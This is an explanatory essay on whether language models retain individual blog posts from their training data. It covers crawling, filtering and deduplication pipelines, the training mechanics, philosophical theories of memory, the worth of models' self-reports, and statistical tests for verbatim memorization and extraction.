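# Do AI models remember individual posts, or only absorb the aggregate of their training data?

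## How a public post reaches a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one by running trillions of words through it, many of them from the public web, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because so much of the training text is public, people who post about artificial intelligence sometimes hear that their words will shape future systems. The essayist Gwern, in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, urges people to write now for that reason. The claim could mean that a model might retain one person's post and recall it on request, or that a large body of text might shift how the model tends to behave, with each text contributing a little. Knowing how writing gets into a model helps in judging how far either is true.

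A 1,000-word blog post about how AI assistants ought to behave comes to roughly 1,300 tokens, the units in which models read text, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its author cannot trace whether it was used to train ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, as Reuters noted in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026). A few developers publish nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, down to the number of web pages that each filter removed. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six newer models from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest of which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Outsiders cannot check whether the closed companies filter more strictly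 or weight their sources differently.

### From the blog to the crawl

First a crawler has to reach the post. A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads what it finds. Most of Olmo 3's training text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes snapshots of the web. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of December 2024, and released the models late in 2025. A post published in January 2025 came too late for these snapshots.

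Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages, but the file cannot enforce this. Ai2's crawler, which collected academic PDFs for Olmo 3, identifies itself by name, obeys robots.txt and does not bypass paywalls. On a hosted blog the platform usually writes the file, so an author's posts can be excluded from a corpus without the author choosing it. Login walls block anonymous crawlers, which see only the login page. Gwern ranks Twitter and Facebook among the least accessible sites for this reason, and also warns against pages that run scripts for many seconds before showing any text. These are one informed writer's opinions from about 2024 and are not based on measurements.

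Some platforms sign licensing deals that sell developers access to their users' writing. Gwern gives the example of Reddit, whose fees a few large companies can afford, and says everyone else has to do without. Some Reddit text still gets to other developers, since Olmo 3's later training data includes 5.9 billion tokens that Ai2 derived from Reddit threads. But where a post is published affects its chances of reaching a model. The same 1,300 tokens might reach only two or three rich developers from a licensed forum, while any developer can get them from a plain page on an open blog.

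### Filters, copies and weights

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on 3.15 billion.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
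| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters are crude. They remove addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, stock spam phrases, and texts that are very short or very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, or repeat themselves. A language detector then discards whatever is not in English. An ordinary English blog post of 1,000 words should get through easily. Its German translation would be discarded, and a post that is mostly code or formulas might be too.

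The next step removes duplicates in three passes. Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, so the pool may hold dozens of copies of one post, and the first pass deletes all but one of the exact copies. The second pass looks for near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers and footers, and keeps the version with the latest crawl date, which may be an aggregator's reprint. The third pass cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words), leaving at least one occurrence in the corpus. Olmo 3's method might therefore cut a long quotation from an essay but would keep the rest, whereas Gwern fears that long quotations could get a whole essay deleted.

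Data processing sometimes removes an author's name but keeps the text. The pipeline for *Dolma* (2024), an earlier Ai2 corpus, deleted repeated paragraphs wherever they occurred. Its documentation gives the example of a byline that appears under every article by the same author.

Our author's odds are better than the one in eighty implied by the fall from 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion, because most of what the pipeline removed after the first filters was copies of documents it kept. About a third of the 9.7 billion distinct documents left at the end went into training. For a decent English post on an open site, this last selection is the main hurdle.

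The selection uses two classifiers. One sorts documents into 24 topics, and the other scores their quality by how closely they resemble good sample texts rather than bad ones. The good samples included ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The bad samples came from a general scrape of the web. A post therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer, whether or not it is true or makes a new point.

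The team decided how much of each topic to include by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting a formula to predict test scores from the mixture, and choosing the mixture with the best predicted result. This sharply raised the share of science, mathematics, technology and software. Within each topic, the team then repeated the best pages. In its published illustration, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times, the maximum. The imagined post might therefore appear anywhere from zero to seven times, and repetition strongly affects whether a model can later recite a text.

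Other developers prepare their data in similar ways. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with an 8.2-trillion-token corpus, lists quality filters, removal of duplicates and extra weight for favoured domains. It also describes a difficulty score that helps set the order of the training material, and a step that masks personal information in text the company collected itself.

Suppose the post survives all of this and appears once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Its 1,300 tokens would make up about 9 parts in 100 billion of the corpus, and seven copies would make up about 60 parts in 100 billion. Human writing now also shares space in training data with machine-written text. The pipelines behind *K2-Horizon* produced about 10 trillion tokens of such text for pretraining.

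### What one training step does

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists entirely of predicting the next token in a stretch of text. Say the post contains the sentence "An assistant should admit when it has guessed." Given the text up to "has", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 250,000 in the larger K2-Horizon models). It might give "guessed" 2%. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 3.9 at 2% and would be 0.7 at 50%.

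A model's weights are the numbers inside it that turn the text so far into those probabilities. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. In its simplest form, the update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

where the learning rate is a small number that keeps each step short (0.00014 at its peak for the largest K2-Horizon model) and the batch is the text that the model processes before each update. According to *K2-Horizon*, that model's batches held 33.5 million tokens, in 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. Our post would fill about a sixth of one sequence, or one token in every 26,000 of the batch. Everything else in the batch pulls on the same weights at the same moment, some of it in the same direction as the post and some of it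 the other way. The run then goes on for 450,000 steps in all.

The algorithm actually used, AdamW, also scales each weight's step by a running record of past gradients and shrinks all the weights very slightly at every step. Under the published settings, the shrinkage alone would leave about 37% of a nudge after about 98,000 further steps, a little over a fifth of the run. In practice, later texts that make the same point can renew the nudge, and texts that contradict that point can undo it much sooner.

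After the step, the training program moves on to the next batch. The post has shifted a very large number of weights by very small amounts, and no part of the model holds a file with the post in it. Olmo 3's larger model has 32 billion weights and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 tokens for every weight, so it would hardly have room for such files. The weights also have no labels that tie them to particular documents. Ai2 (2025) offers a tool called OlmoTrace that shows users which training documents contain the same wording as a model's answer by searching the corpus, which Ai2 stores separately from the model. A model might still be able to reproduce a text, but only from the same weights it uses to write everything else.

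### After pretraining

The next stage, midtraining, is shorter, and the model still predicts the next token but on selected, higher-quality text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. About 22 billion of them came from high-scoring web pages, some 18 million documents compared with 3.15 billion in pretraining. Few posts are selected, but one that was would make up a share of Olmo 3's midtraining roughly sixty times larger than its share of pretraining.

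A post may also be rewritten before it is used in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit forums with academic content and had a commercial model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the threads as multiple-choice questions. If our author had published the argument there, the new model might have trained on its substance in one of those questions, without the author's wording or name. An author who later searched the training data for a sentence from the post would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the post had not been used.

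Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained separate copies in five areas, including search, scientific reasoning and following instructions. An automatic checker scored each attempt, and the team then merged the copies into one model. Little of the post-training material comes directly from blog posts. But post-training adjusts the same weights that the post slightly changed months earlier, so it can strengthen, suppress or redirect whatever the model learned in pretraining.

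### Four ways to seem to know a post

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Suppose the author now asks a chatbot about the post and gets a good summary. The post may be in the weights, but three other explanations are more ordinary. All three involve the context, which is the text available to the model while it answers.

The author may have pasted the post into the conversation. The model then reads the text directly, but a new conversation starts without it. This can go unnoticed because contexts have become so large. K2-Horizon's largest model can take in about 512,000 tokens, enough for some 400 posts of this length, so text the user supplied hours earlier in a long session can still be in the context.

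With web search, the product automatically sends a query, downloads a few pages and pastes their text into the context before the model replies. A chatbot that correctly summarises a post from last week almost certainly got it this way. Training contributes indirectly. *K2-Horizon* describes a round of reward training in which a model learns to search, which lets it find posts that were not in any training corpus.

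The last explanation is the "memory" feature of some chat products, whose name can be confusing. The product writes notes about a user, stores them outside the weights and inserts them into that user's later conversations. If the author mentioned the blog in March, the assistant may bring it up in May. The notes do not affect conversations on other people's accounts, because the model itself has not changed.

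To test whether a model's weights retain a post, its author therefore needs to start a new conversation, switch off search and memory, and ask about the post without giving its title or any of its text. Even then, a correct answer may be a guess, because a model trained on thousands of posts about a subject can often predict the argument of another.

Conversations can also become training data. If a provider's terms and the user's settings allow training on chats, a post that someone pastes into a chat today could enter a later model's corpus, perhaps with that person's comments attached. Unlike a memory note, which takes effect within days and only for one account, text from a chat would first have to pass through selection and training, and would then affect a model that everyone uses. Terms can differ between types of account, and providers revise them, so it helps to check the current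 version. For posts on the open web, authors can learn from a company's policy what kinds of material it collects, but outsiders can't check whether a particular post was included while the corpus is closed. Anyone can search Olmo 3's training data for a particular post.

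## What it would mean for a model to remember a post

Suppose the author of our 1,000-word post searches Olmo 3's training data and finds the post there. The author then knows that the model trained on it, but whether the model remembers it depends on what "remember" means. Philosophers and psychologists have distinguished several senses of the word, nearly always with humans in mind.

In a broad sense, memory can cover any change in an agent's behavioural tendencies that comes from its experience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017). If training is a kind of experience, any post with a lasting effect on a model's behaviour has left a memory, however small. *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, an article about AI as an extension of the past, goes further and treats every application of AI as an act of memory. But people who hope that a model will remember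 their post usually expect it to be able to tell them something about the post.

### Remembering an event and knowing a fact

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving separated episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own past, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. A woman who remembers speaking at a conference in Budapest has an episodic memory, while her memory that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic. A memory about one's own past can also be semantic. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who knows that he visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child only because his parents told him later. He remembers the visit as a fact about himself.

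Tulving first defined episodic memory by its content: what happened, where and when. Later he made the experience of remembering central, calling it autonoetic consciousness, the sense of travelling back in time to relive an event. A machine could meet the earlier criterion by giving the right details, but nobody knows how to check the later one from outside. Researchers who study animal memory have the same problem, and some consider only what, where and when, using the term "episodic-like" memory to leave out the experience.

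A model's weights hold something much closer to semantic memory than to episodic memory. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI agents would need for long-term work, lists five properties of episodic memory. It lasts, the system can reason about it explicitly, it can form from a single exposure, it concerns one particular instance, and it includes the circumstances of that instance. Semantic memory lacks the last two, and pretraining gives a model little chance to acquire them. The training program computes its loss on the text alone. Unless a post includes its date and address, the model has nothing to learn them from, and it gets no signal about when in the training run it processed the post.

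Papers that attribute episodic memory to language models tend to place it in the context rather than in the weights. *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024) matches Tulving's memory systems to parts of a model and treats the context as episodic memory because it preserves the order in which text arrived. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also looks for memory of order within long contexts. Neither proposal implies that a model remembers reading a post during training.

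Other researchers make weaker claims. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge, roughly an internal structure that explains a range of answers without the model having to state it. A model could have such knowledge without any memory of where it came from. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems for language models, uses Tulving's terms as a vocabulary for engineers and warns against taking them as evidence that the systems are equivalent to human memory. Gentry and Buckner (2024), in *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, argue that episodic and semantic memory are not distinct natural kinds, meaning categories that exist in nature whether or not anyone draws the line. If they are right, some cases will fall between the two, in people as well as in machines.

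### The causal theory and its trace

The psychologists' distinction sorts memories into kinds. Philosophers have mostly asked what separates a memory from something one merely imagines. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the most influential answer in "Remembering" (1966), and according to *Representing the past*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Sarah Robins, their causal theory is still the default view. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, state its conditions. A person remembers a past event if and only if

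1. the person now represents the event,
2. the person experienced the event when it took place, and
3. a causal connection, which a memory trace sustains, links the experience to the present representation.

Most of the work went into the causal condition. Michaelian and Robins explain it with the example of Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. In one version, Roger starts inventing stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. He represents the show accurately and he was there, but he isn't remembering it, because being there played no part in producing the story.

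A causal connection alone is not enough for remembering, however. Suppose Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. Roger's evening at the show caused his present knowledge, by way of Lane, but he has relearned it rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the connection to run through a trace, a state that the experience left inside the person. Someone can be reminded, even extensively, and still remember, as long as the trace also helps produce the recollection.

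An inner state left by an event counts as a memory trace only if it carries the content of what is remembered. Suppose somebody hypnotised Roger at the show, and he has since been able to fall into a state where he believes whatever Lane tells him about it. The show left something lasting in Roger that helps to produce his belief, but it holds no information about the show. Martin and Deutscher compared the trace to the grooves of a record and called it a structural analogue of the experience, containing at least as much information as the person recalls. Deutscher (2017) explains in *Memory* that, on this view, we remember only to the extent that we retain such an analogue of some aspect of the event, and we imagine or infer the rest. Remembering therefore comes in degrees, which fits a model that has kept a post's main claim but lost its wording.

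A model may be unable to meet these conditions from the start if "experienced" implies consciousness. Reading the word as "trained on" avoids that problem but leaves another, because Martin and Deutscher assumed that each memory has its own trace with its own content. A post has no weights of its own, since every other text in the corpus shifts the same ones.

Philosophers have faced the same difficulty with human memory. John Sutton argued in 1998 that memories "are blended, not laid down independently once and for all". He and others who think memory traces are distributed drew on connectionism, the study of networks that store information in the strengths of their connections. Today's language models are networks of this type. Michaelian and Robins point out that nobody has explained in detail how such blended traces could tie a memory to one event when many experiences have adjusted the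 same connections.

With a model, at least, researchers can look for the tie directly. They can train the model twice, once with the post and once without, and compare how well the two versions predict the post. The difference, called counterfactual memorization, shows whether the post left information behind, without anyone having to find where the weights store it. A causal theorist who accepts distributed traces could take a clear difference as evidence of such a trace, though the difference might reflect very little content.

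### Remembering as imagining

Kourken Michaelian at first tried to repair the causal theory and then gave it up. People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, drawing on many experiences and often adding new material. His repaired theory allowed new material as long as some of the content came from the original event. But research on reconstruction suggested to him that the same mental process may be at work whether or not any of the content comes from the event. Other studies indicate that people use the same system to remember the past and imagine the future. He concluded that remembering is simply imagining the past, and that it needs neither a trace nor a causal link to the event.

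This simulation theory still separates good memories from fantasies. In Michaelian's version, a memory has to come from a reliable system for representing events in the person's own past. Opponents object that the theory doesn't require a link to the event, and that Roger's reconstruction after his accident was accurate without one. Michaelian can answer that Roger's damaged system was unreliable and got the show right by luck. Some philosophers agree with him that memory is constructive but think science can't explain it without traces.

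The theory allows a memory to be composed afresh, as language models compose all their answers, but it strictly requires the process to be reliable. If a model asked to recall a blog post is as likely to write a plausible invention as the real text, the process is unreliable, and an occasional accurate result does not count as a memory.

### Four separate questions

For a post and a model, the theories suggest four questions that one can answer independently.

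- Does the model encode this text, in the sense that its weights hold information about it that general knowledge of the language doesn't explain?
- Can the model reproduce the text?
- Can it say who wrote the text?
- Does it recall having read the text?

Encoding a post corresponds to the memory trace in the causal theory of memory, and reproducing the post is one way of representing it now. The post's author is among the circumstances a model would have to recall to meet Tulving's early criterion for episodic memory. In his later sense of the term, only recalling the act of reading the post would be episodic memory.

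A model can encode a text that it cannot reproduce. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models learn facts, observes that models very often learn facts and styles without being able to repeat any document that contained them. Wang and Li (2024), in *Schrodinger's Memory*, take the stricter view that a model's memory is indeterminate until somebody queries it and reads the output. On that view, reproduction is the only evidence of encoding. But comparing a model trained with the post to one trained without it can reveal information that neither model would ever write out.

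A model can also complete a passage that was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed from a training corpus all the passages that a model had completed word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them, in some cases because near-copies or short overlapping fragments had stayed in the data. Models can also recognize the writer of a text they never trained on. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, could often name the author of something published after its training data ended.

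### Five hard cases

The answers below assume that the model has no web search except in the last case.

| Case | Encodes the text? | Can reproduce it? | Can name the author? | Recalls reading it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech quoted on thousands of pages | Yes, the speech but no particular page | Yes | Usually | No sign of it |
| A unique typo that the model repeats | Very probably, at least in part | At least the typo | Not necessarily | No sign of it |
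| A post known only through summaries | Its gist, not its text | No | If the summaries name the author | No, it never trained on the post |
| A correct guess at a predictable sentence | No | Yes, by prediction | No | No |
| A post found by web search | Not in the weights | Yes, while it is in the context | If the page does | Only within the conversation |

A model that recites the speech has semantic memory of it, much as people know a national anthem by heart without recalling any occasion on which they heard it. A causal theorist can accept that the model remembers the speech, since the pages that quote it together left a trace with the right content. But it does not follow that the model remembers any one of those pages. If a blogger who quoted the speech in 2019 had left it out, the model would recite it just as well.

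The typo gives a single author better evidence. Suppose our post contains the sentence "An assistant should admit when it has guested", with "guested" a typo for "guessed", and the model completes the sentence with the same typo. A model trained without the post might give "guested" a probability of one in a million, and a model trained with it 30%. The loss on that word falls by ln(0.30 / 0.000001), or about 12.6, which general knowledge of English can't explain. The author would still need to rule out copies, since the model could have learned the typo from a single reprint or quotation.

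Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who paints what he takes to be an imaginary scene, but it turns out to match one he saw as a child. They count this as remembering, even though he doesn't believe he is remembering anything. By the same reasoning, the model remembers the sentence. Two later amendments to the causal theory add requirements that count against this. Dorothea Debus requires that the person be disposed to take the memory into account when judging the past, and Stanley Klein requires the feeling of reliving the event. The model gives no sign of either. If it merely writes "guested" now and then in unrelated answers, that is closer to a habit, and it doesn't count as remembering the post even under the original causal theory, because the model isn't representing the post at all.

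A model that knows a post only through summaries does not remember it under the causal theory, which requires the model to have experienced the post itself. The simulation theory gives the same result, because it still requires an event in the rememberer's own past. The model can know as a matter of fact what the post argued, and perhaps who argued it, much like the man whose parents told him about the CN Tower, except that he had been there. If the post had been in the training data but left no lasting trace, the summaries would do for the model what Lane did for Roger, and the model would have relearned the argument. A user would get the same answer either way. The post still helped to cause that answer, since the summaries would not exist without it, so an author can influence a model that was never trained on their writing.

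The theories disagree most sharply about correct guesses. Given "An assistant should admit when it has", a model that has never seen the post might well continue with "guessed". A causal theorist would say this isn't remembering, as with Roger's lucky story, because no trace of the post was involved. A simulation theorist can't reject it for that reason alone and has to ask whether the system reliably gets such sentences right and whether it was aiming at something in its own past. A good model may well be reliable about predictable sentences, but predicting the next word doesn't require it to aim at its past, so the guess probably doesn't count as remembering on Michaelian's version of the simulation theory either.

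The guess is harder to classify if the model did train on the post. Suppose the probability of the sentence is 20% without the post and 22% with it. The loss falls by about 0.1, so the post had some effect, but the model would have produced the sentence almost as often without it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes rote memorization of a string from learning the patterns of the language well enough to predict it, and reports that different definitions of memorization classify the same strings differently. Statistical tests on finished models are little help with single sentences. Most tests for whether a model trained on a text do barely better than chance, according to earlier work that *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reviews.

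A model with web search may quote a whole post accurately and name its author even if its weights hold nothing about the post. Whether this is memory depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory as a persistent state that a system writes and can later read, and it includes external stores. Some philosophers likewise count a person's notebook as part of that person's memory. Martin and Deutscher's version of the causal theory requires an inner state from the original experience, so a model that looks the post up is reading it, perhaps for the first time, rather than remembering it. Twenty messages later in the same conversation, the model can correctly refer back to the page it opened, which is the episodic-like memory that some researchers find in the context.

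### When a model claims to remember

Asking a chatbot whether it remembers a post doesn't settle the question. A model can produce the sentence "I remember reading that" without any awareness of remembering, since people have written it many times in the text on which it trained. Tulving called this subjective awareness one of the most salient features of a person's memory, and *Memory GAPS* (2024) explores whether his framework applies to language models.

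According to Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, a model's report about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the model that produces it and depends on the state it describes. She tested these conditions on claims about consciousness, using two families of small models with public training data, Pythia and OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. She generated about 90,000 continuations across 66 pretraining checkpoints and, for OLMo 2, three stages of post-training. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose afterwards. The models' answers also changed with the framing of the question, but leaving out the formatting that marks an assistant's turn changed them more than any rewording did.

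None of the models met both conditions. When a model fresh from pretraining writes "I", it is usually continuing in the voice of a human narrator, so its report fails the first. After post-training, "I" may well refer to an AI assistant, but the report fails the second because it reflects the example dialogues and the framing, with no sign that it depends on the state in question. Šekrst stresses that this discredits denials as much as affirmations. The same should hold for a model's reports about what it has read. A chatbot's statement that it can't recall individual training documents may be true, but it may also be a phrase from the dialogues that taught it how to answer such questions.

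Her models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and consciousness is much harder to report on than familiarity with a text. There is also evidence that self-reports can carry information. Desai and colleagues asked models how well they knew a writer, giving only the name, and then tested whether they could identify that writer's work. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it claimed to know well, and of fewer than 2% of texts by authors it claimed not to know at all. Its ratings evidently depend on something real, but a model can become familiar with a name from hundreds of pages, many of them by other people, so this familiarity does not show that it encodes any particular page.

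People, too, often infer where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Memories of real experiences tend to contain more detail than memories of imagined ones, and people judge partly by that, sometimes wrongly. A model might conceivably do something similar, such as classifying a text as one it was trained on if it can predict the text unusually easily. This method would be unreliable for famous quotations and clichés, which are easy to predict even in a text the model wasn't trained on.

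An author can test how much a chatbot's claim to remember a post is worth by asking it, in the same words and with search and memory features off, about posts it cannot have trained on, such as the author's own posts from after its training data ended. Suppose the model claims to remember 80% of the posts in its training data and 70% of those outside it, and the author initially thought there was a 30% chance that a particular post was in the data. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" raises this to about 33%, and a "no" lowers it to about 22%.

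## When a model can reproduce a text word for word

A chatbot's claim to remember a post is weak evidence, so researchers try to make the model reproduce the text. When a model outputs text it has memorized, they call it extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words). Our imagined 1,000-word post would supply 13 of these 100-token passages.

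The simplest version of the test uses greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable token at every step. This gives a yes-or-no result, which can mislead in both directions. If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would produce the passage only about one time in 200 (0.9 to the 50th power). If the model instead gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 99% and the last one 40%, with another token at 60%, greedy decoding always gets the last token wrong. The passage then fails the test, although random picking would produce it about one time in four.

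Researchers who have the weights can skip the writing and calculate the probability directly. They feed in the true text, read off the probability the model gives to each next token, and multiply:

P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Every passage then has a score on a continuous scale, and the researchers have to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence of memorization.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

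In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), security researcher Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write out hundreds of passages from its training data. Another team led by Carlini measured what makes this more likely in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). Larger models reproduced more of their training text, and models of every size reproduced more when a passage appeared more often in the corpus or when the prompt was longer. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models they trained on a corpus without duplicates wrote out memorized text about a tenth as often.

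Repetition has this effect because training on each copy of a post pushes the same weights again. Even after a developer removes duplicates, a model may train on a sentence many more times than its author published it, because short quotations on other people's pages remain in the data and Ai2 repeats the pages it rates highest.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt length in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* They drew 50,000 passages at random from the ordinary web pages in a public training corpus and tested three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, with prompts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Longer prompts made the models more likely to produce the original next 32 tokens. The team also placed other documents before the prompt, as happens when a chatbot searches the web. This changed whether some passages counted as extractable, but almost all of those were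 already close to the cut-off.

Some of the rise in extraction rate with prompt length may not reflect memorization, because a longer excerpt also makes it easier to continue a text the model has never seen. The same doubt applies to any extraction rate that researchers measure only on training text.

### Why reproduction proves nothing by itself

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) begin *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a case where a model can reproduce text without having memorized it. They gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and asked it to repeat them. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from newer entries it had never seen, since it only had to copy the prompt.

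The problem also affects a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, the method succeeded on hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take. It also succeeded on a remark basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the method's success isn't evidence that it did.

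To test whether a model reproduces a passage because it memorized it, researchers run the same procedure on training passages and on similar passages that were not in the training data. The model cannot have memorized the unseen passages, so their scores show how well it can do with general knowledge of the language alone. Only higher scores on the training passages support a claim of memorization.

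A text counts as "unseen" only if the training data also contains no near-copies of it. A model trained on a reprint of a post with two words changed has, for practical purposes, trained on the post. Cooper and colleagues make this point in reply to Liu and colleagues, whose model completed passages they had removed from its training data. On this view, the model had still seen any passage whose near-copies remained in the data. This is a fair reply to the question of whether the weights encode the wording. An author may also want to know whether the wording came from their own page or from someone's reprint, which the matched comparison cannot show.

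### Setting the threshold

Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test to decide how far above the baseline a score must be. This statistical method ranks a new case among known ones, and it works in five steps.

1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates.
2. Collect N comparable passages that the model has not seen, called controls.
3. Choose α, the tolerable rate of false positives, before looking at any scores.
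4. Score the candidates and the controls in exactly the same way.
5. For each candidate, calculate p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1), and claim memorization only if p is no greater than α.

Suppose our post's author has published 19 similar posts since the model's training data ended. The author takes one passage from each as a control and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%. In this invented example, the three highest control scores are 3 × 10⁻⁶, 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁹, and the other 16 are lower. The author then scores three passages from the old post.

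| Passage from the old post | Score | Controls at least as high | p | Claim at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Middle | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Yes |
| Ending | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No |

The threshold is in effect the second-highest control score, 4 × 10⁻⁸. If the model had never seen the opening, its score would be another draw from the same pool as the 19 controls, equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It would rank in the top two by chance 2 times in 20, which is the 10% the author agreed to accept. This holds however the scores are distributed, which is useful when they range over many powers of ten.

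A stricter author who accepts only 5% has to use the highest control score as the threshold, and only the opening passes. With 19 controls, p cannot fall below 1/20, so the author could not claim anything at 1%. A claim at that level requires at least 99 controls.

The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. If the author tests all 13 passages of the post at 10%, they should expect 1.3 false claims even if the model never saw the post, so one or two hits would mean very little. A low score isn't evidence that the model never saw a passage, because the ending may have left information in the weights that a different prompt would bring out.

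The result also depends on how well the controls match the candidates, and Cooper and colleagues say that in practice they can only make a best effort at this. Newer posts used as controls might discuss newer events, which an older model predicts badly. The controls would then score too low, and an ordinary old passage could be mistaken for a memorized one. Controls that score too high do less harm. If a newer post quotes an old text that the model has memorized, that control scores high and raises the threshold for all the candidates.

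### Short endings and long ones

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, so they could check what the model was trained on. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and asked it to produce the next 10 or 50.

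With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token endings from its training data and correctly produced 1.84% of unseen endings. Ten tokens are only seven or eight words, and a good model can often predict how an encyclopedia sentence will end. A study that tested only training passages would have counted the whole 7.54% as memorization.

With 50-token endings, the model reproduced far fewer training passages (0.74%), but it reproduced only 0.04% of unseen ones. That 0.04% came from a single control that turned out to contain training text. An exact match of this length is therefore almost always good evidence that the model remembers the text.

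The continuous scores show the same contrast. To keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because so many unseen endings also had probabilities near 100%. A 50-token ending needed only about 9 in a million. Short matches are more common, but after subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues could attribute only 1.06% of the short endings to memorization, compared with 2.64% of the long ones.

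Cooper, the lead researcher on the conformal test, wrote *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked him about using another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in lawsuits. That paper reports that further training lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Cooper objects that it counts matches far too short to be valid evidence, that its prompts may give away some of the text, and that it tests no unseen books for comparison. He is defending his own approach, but the Wikipedia results support his objection to short matches.

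### Memorized and still out of reach

An author usually cares about one text rather than a rate across thousands of texts. For single documents, Cooper and colleagues replace the conformal test with what they call a census. They slide a 100-token window along a whole book, score the second half of each window given the first, and calculate how much of the book falls in windows scoring above a threshold.

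They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on four books from its training data. For each book, they used a newer one by the same author as the control. They paired Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The newer novel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which certainly appeared elsewhere in the training data, so they removed such quotations from the controls. They then set the threshold at the highest score of any remaining passage in the newer book.

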